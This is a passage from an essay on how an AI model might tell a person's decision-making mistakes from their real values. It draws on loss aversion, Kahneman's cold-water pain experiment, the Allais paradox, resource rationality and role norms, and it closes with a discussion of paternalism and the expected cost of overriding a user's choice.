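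Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They say economists have given no reason to believe that such an agent exists. Psychology has to explain consistent choices as well as inconsistent ones, and there may be no part of the mind that already has a consistent preference about everything.

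In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. It is hard to argue that being given a mug is a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

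Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he makes no error by taking the more prominent item, as Joe does. So removing every fault in Joe's reasoning might not reveal a hidden preference for fruit or cake.

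The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a form of purification. He regards a preference as a person's overall judgement, based on everything they consider relevant. On this view, someone who judges the cake better than the fruit when the cake is at the front of the counter, but worse when it is at the back, contradicts themselves if they agree that position is irrelevant. Infante and colleagues reply that sound reasoning may not produce a judgement about every pair of options. In a later reply to Hausman, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

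*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Broadly, procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purification only has to make preferences fit together, it doesn't have to assume an inner agent who has already reasoned to the right answer. This answers the psychological objection, but a designer would still have to choose among several consistent sets of preferences. For example, a student could consistently value the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

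Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. Some energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by the tariffs often pay more than they need to. We can reasonably assume they would rather pay less. Mishearing the odds of a bet is similar, because the person got a fact wrong. Infante and colleagues' objection is stronger against an assistant that replaces a loss weight of 2 with 1, because the assistant has no such fact to rely on.

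### Remembered pain and felt pain

Another test sets choices aside and looks at how people feel as events happen. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "experienced utility". In its simplest form, it is a sum over all the moments of an experience:

experienced utility = Σ (how good or bad a moment feels × how long it lasts)

On this test, a choice is a mistake if another available option would have given the person a higher total.

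*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) showed that people do not always choose this way. Thirty-two male students held one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The order of the trials varied, and the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The students then chose one trial to repeat.

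The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus half a minute of milder pain, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat the longer one. In a second group, who did not report their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a "peak-and-end" rule: people judge a past experience mainly by its worst and final moments. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was about 8.4 in both trials, and in the longer trial it then fell by 2.65, to about 5.7. The worst and final moments average about 8.4 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the long trial seems better in memory. But if discomfort fell steadily, the extra 30 seconds added about 30 × 7 = 210 units to the total. As the explanation predicts, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split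 almost evenly.

On average, the students wrongly rated the longer trial as having caused less discomfort overall, so they were not trading pain for a pleasant memory. Most knew it had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The researchers also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. This is good evidence of a mistake, because the choice rested on a false belief about the discomfort the students were trying to avoid.

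Momentary feeling may not always deserve priority over memory, because memories of a painful medical procedure can affect whether a patient returns for further treatment. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that the patient remembers it more favourably. Few patients would agree to this in advance if a better memory were the only benefit, but those who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one again. The researchers say there may be no simple answer to which preference should take priority. Perrett (1999) argues in *Preferring more pain to less* that the results pose no serious ethical dilemma.

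A patient might reasonably accept a minute of mild pain to avoid months of dread before the next appointment. The experience test can count that dread, because dread is also a momentary feeling. But the test cannot count anything the person cares about apart from how they feel, such as whether a friend is honest with them. It also depends on reports of feelings, and people's judgements of their own happiness shift with whatever they are thinking about.

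An assistant applying this test to the declined bet would compare how badly and for how long losing $100 would hurt the person with how much they would enjoy winning $110. If the loss would make them miserable for a week, the refusal was sensible. It was probably a mistake if they would forget the loss within an hour, even if they still dislike the idea of the bet.

### Standing by a choice

A designer who distrusts both experts and momentary feelings could ask people whether they stand by what they did. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposes that behaviour is rational for a person if they do not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The best-known test case began at a conference in Paris in 1952, when Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage two pairs of gambles over lunch. Savage later described them as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

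| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather have a certain fortune than risk getting nothing. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the chances of winning are almost the same (10% and 11%) and the prize is much larger. Savage chose this way too, which contradicted his own theory that rational people maximize expected utility. If u is the utility of a prize and getting nothing has a utility of 0, his two preferences require:

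Gamble 1 over 2: 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000)

Gamble 4 over 3: 0.10 × u($2,500,000) > 0.11 × u($500,000)

No values of u satisfy both. Within each pair of gambles in the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so Savage thought they should not affect the decision. The other 11 tickets offer the same choice in both pairs. After looking at the gambles this way, he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

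Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that breaking a rule of consistency does not show which choice was wrong. Savage could also have become consistent by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. They accept that he corrected an error by his own standards, but deny that this gives behavioural scientists a way to identify errors in other people's choices.

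Others do not always react as Savage did. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people similar problems, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Breaking Savage's rule was still the most common pattern, so the explanation had not led people to converge on the supposedly rational answer. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments support the result.

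Some evidence also supports Savage. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them make lottery choices that could break those rules. Many people wanted to follow the rules, and changed their choices when they saw that the two conflicted. Herweg and colleagues suspect that this design made the rules look too attractive, partly because it presented them alongside nonsensical ones. The experiment also offered revisions only to people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it.

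In their own experiment, Herweg and colleagues used only sensible rules and let every participant reconsider. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants, and 52% of these intentionally broke at least one rule.

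One of their problems shows why someone might do this:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and B only a 38% chance, so A is better whatever the person's attitude to risk. But someone who picks A may get nothing and see that B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 people chose B. They may have accepted slightly worse odds to avoid that regret. However, of the four types of violation that Herweg and colleagues studied, this was the only one in which intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes.

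Endorsement tests one person's disposition, not a bias in general. An assistant could show the person who declined the bet what would probably happen if they took a hundred such bets, then ask whether they still want to refuse each one. Some people would change their minds and others would not, so the assistant could treat loss aversion as a mistake in one person and a value in another. But the answer may depend on which arguments the person hears and how well they understand them. People may also endorse shame that others taught them.

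### Shortcuts and limited thought

Some researchers explain biases as efficient ways to use a limited brain. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this idea "resource rationality", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it for AI systems that learn from people. A resource-rational person uses the way of thinking with the highest value of:

expected reward from the resulting decisions − cost of the thinking

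Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of habits, which save people the effort of making a new plan each time. Suppose comparing routes to work would take a commuter five minutes each morning and save three minutes of driving on average. The commuter does better by always taking the same road, even though it is sometimes slower.

A shortcut can be efficient without being something the person values. A commuter might take the usual road every day because comparing routes takes effort. An assistant that can compare them in a second has no reason to copy this habit, and if it concluded that the commuter loves the road, it would send them into traffic jams. One test is whether the person would still want the same thing if thinking took no effort. A commuter who takes the road for its view would still choose it, unlike one who only wants to avoid planning.

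Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assuming resource rationality may help a machine get around the impossibility theorem. The assumption rules out the explanation that a person wants to lose money and always fails, because constantly defeating one's own aims is not an efficient use of thought. It also gives more weight to decisions that people considered for longer. But the assumption is still normative, and a designer who can freely adjust both the reward function and the cost of thinking can make very different behaviours look efficient.

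Loss aversion is a difficult case for this test. It could be a rule that takes little thought and protects people from bets they do not fully understand, in which case they should not need it for a small bet with known odds. But it could also reflect how much losses hurt, and then it would remain even if thinking took no effort. We cannot tell which explanation is right by assuming that people use their brains efficiently.

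### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether AI should satisfy whatever preferences remain once designers have removed the mistakes. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, so a ranking of options leaves out why the person ranked them that way. Without those reasons, an AI may extend the ranking to new situations in ways the person would reject.

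People may also have no preference between some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say which is better, yet not regard the two as equally good. A reward function gives each option a single number, so it would have to rank one above the other or score them equally. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, which makes it unclear what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with them.

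Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms that suit its role. A system with a narrow job would follow standards for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For the declined bet, the norms might require an assistant to explain the odds clearly, never to risk a client's money without permission, and to follow the client's decision once the client understands the offer. The assistant could then act without settling whether loss aversion belongs in the client's planner or reward function.

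This is an advantage, because people who disagree about loss aversion might still agree on how a financial adviser should behave. But people writing the norms still have to decide what counts as a serious mistake, because most would want an adviser to warn clients about one. They also have to decide what an assistant with standing permission to invest should do when it cannot ask the user.

### Four cases

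Four tendencies show how these approaches work. The first is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, but if they neglect the base rate, they may think it is 90% and ask for surgery.

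The other three are loss aversion, impatience, and partiality to family. The declined bet is an example of loss aversion. Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of using it shows impatience. A parent shows partiality by paying for their child's music lessons when the money would do more good for a stranger.

| Approach | Base-rate neglect | Loss aversion | Impatience | Partiality to family |
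|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Mistake | Counts as a preference, unless rewording changes the choice | No verdict if earlier and later choices conflict | Value |
| Experience | Mistake if it leads to worse experiences | Depends on how much losses hurt | Mistake if the delayed benefit feels better overall | Counts only if it makes the person feel better |
| Endorsement | Usually a mistake | Varies between people | May depend on when we ask | Usually a value |
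| Resource rationality | Shortcut | Could be a shortcut or a value | Could be a shortcut or a value | Mostly a value |
| Norms of a good assistant | Correct the figure | Explain the odds and follow the person's decision | Help with plans the person has chosen | Respect it, unless the role requires fairness |

The tests give the most consistent results for base-rate neglect because it leads to a false belief about something the person already cares about. The patient wants to be healthy but misjudges the probability of being ill.

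There is also broad agreement about partiality. Parents may be partial to their own children partly because they know best what those children need, but most would still favour their children if they knew everyone's needs equally well. The experience test fits this case badly because it measures how much the child's welfare matters to the parent only by the parent's feelings, so it could favour a comforting lie about how the child is doing. Some moral philosophers think people should be more impartial, but an assistant can accept this claim about what parents ought to value without misunderstanding what they do value. Someone hiring for a public office should not favour relatives, however much they love them, and role norms capture this better than the other approaches.

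The tests disagree about loss aversion and impatience because neither bias has to involve a false belief. A person can know the exact odds and still dislike losing, or know what exercise would do for them next month and still want to go home. Under the experience test, exercise is the better choice if the later benefit is large enough, but this assumes that a moment next month matters as much as one today, which an impatient person may deny.

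### Paternalism and the cost of obedience

If an assistant corrects people's choices, its designers can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's decisions for their own good. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) says that most economists hold an anti-paternalist ideal, and discusses whether welfare economics can live up to it when people's preferences are inconsistent. Calling a choice a mistake can make interference sound more acceptable than it is. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child really does want the chocolate and isn't mistaken to want it.

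Obeying every choice can also harm people. Suppose the surgery in the example above is worth 100 to someone who has the disease and −50 to someone who does not. A patient who believes they have a 90% chance of being ill expects a benefit of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. At the true probability of 9%, the expected value is 0.09 × 100 − 0.91 × 50 = −36.5. An assistant that booked the surgery without comment would obey the patient without helping them. Designers who optimize feeds for engagement make a similar error when they treat every click as evidence of what the user wants on reflection.

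The declined bet shows why an assistant should often hesitate to override someone anyway. Let p be the probability that the person's loss aversion is a distortion. If it is, accepting the bet on their behalf is worth $5 to them. If they really do give losses twice the weight of gains, it is worth −$45. The expected value of overriding their refusal is:

5p − 45(1 − p) = 50p − 45

Overriding the refusal has a positive expected value only if p, the probability that the refusal was a mistake, is above 0.9. An assistant that is 80% sure the refusal was a mistake should still respect it, because overriding a real concern would do nine times as much harm as obeying a distortion. The threshold would be higher still if the calculation included any resentment the person would feel if the assistant gambled their money against their wishes.

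Designers can avoid much of this conflict by having an assistant inform people instead of acting against their wishes. It can tell the patient that the chance of disease is 9% and show the bettor what a hundred bets would probably pay. Hausman and Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish rational persuasion from using flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. They think this kind of steering reduces people's control over their own evaluations, even when it benefits them.

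Informing people is not perfectly neutral. An assistant has to choose which facts to mention first, just as a cafeteria, in Thaler and Sunstein's example, has to put some food at the front. If a person refuses the bet when they hear about gains and losses but accepts when they hear about final balances, the assistant could steer them either way. It can at least give both descriptions and tell the person that their answer tends to depend on which one they hear. If they are still unsure, it can leave their money where it is, which costs them $5 on average if they care only about dollars. That cost adds up over hundreds of such offers, so the assistant would do better to ask the person once for a general policy and let them change it later.
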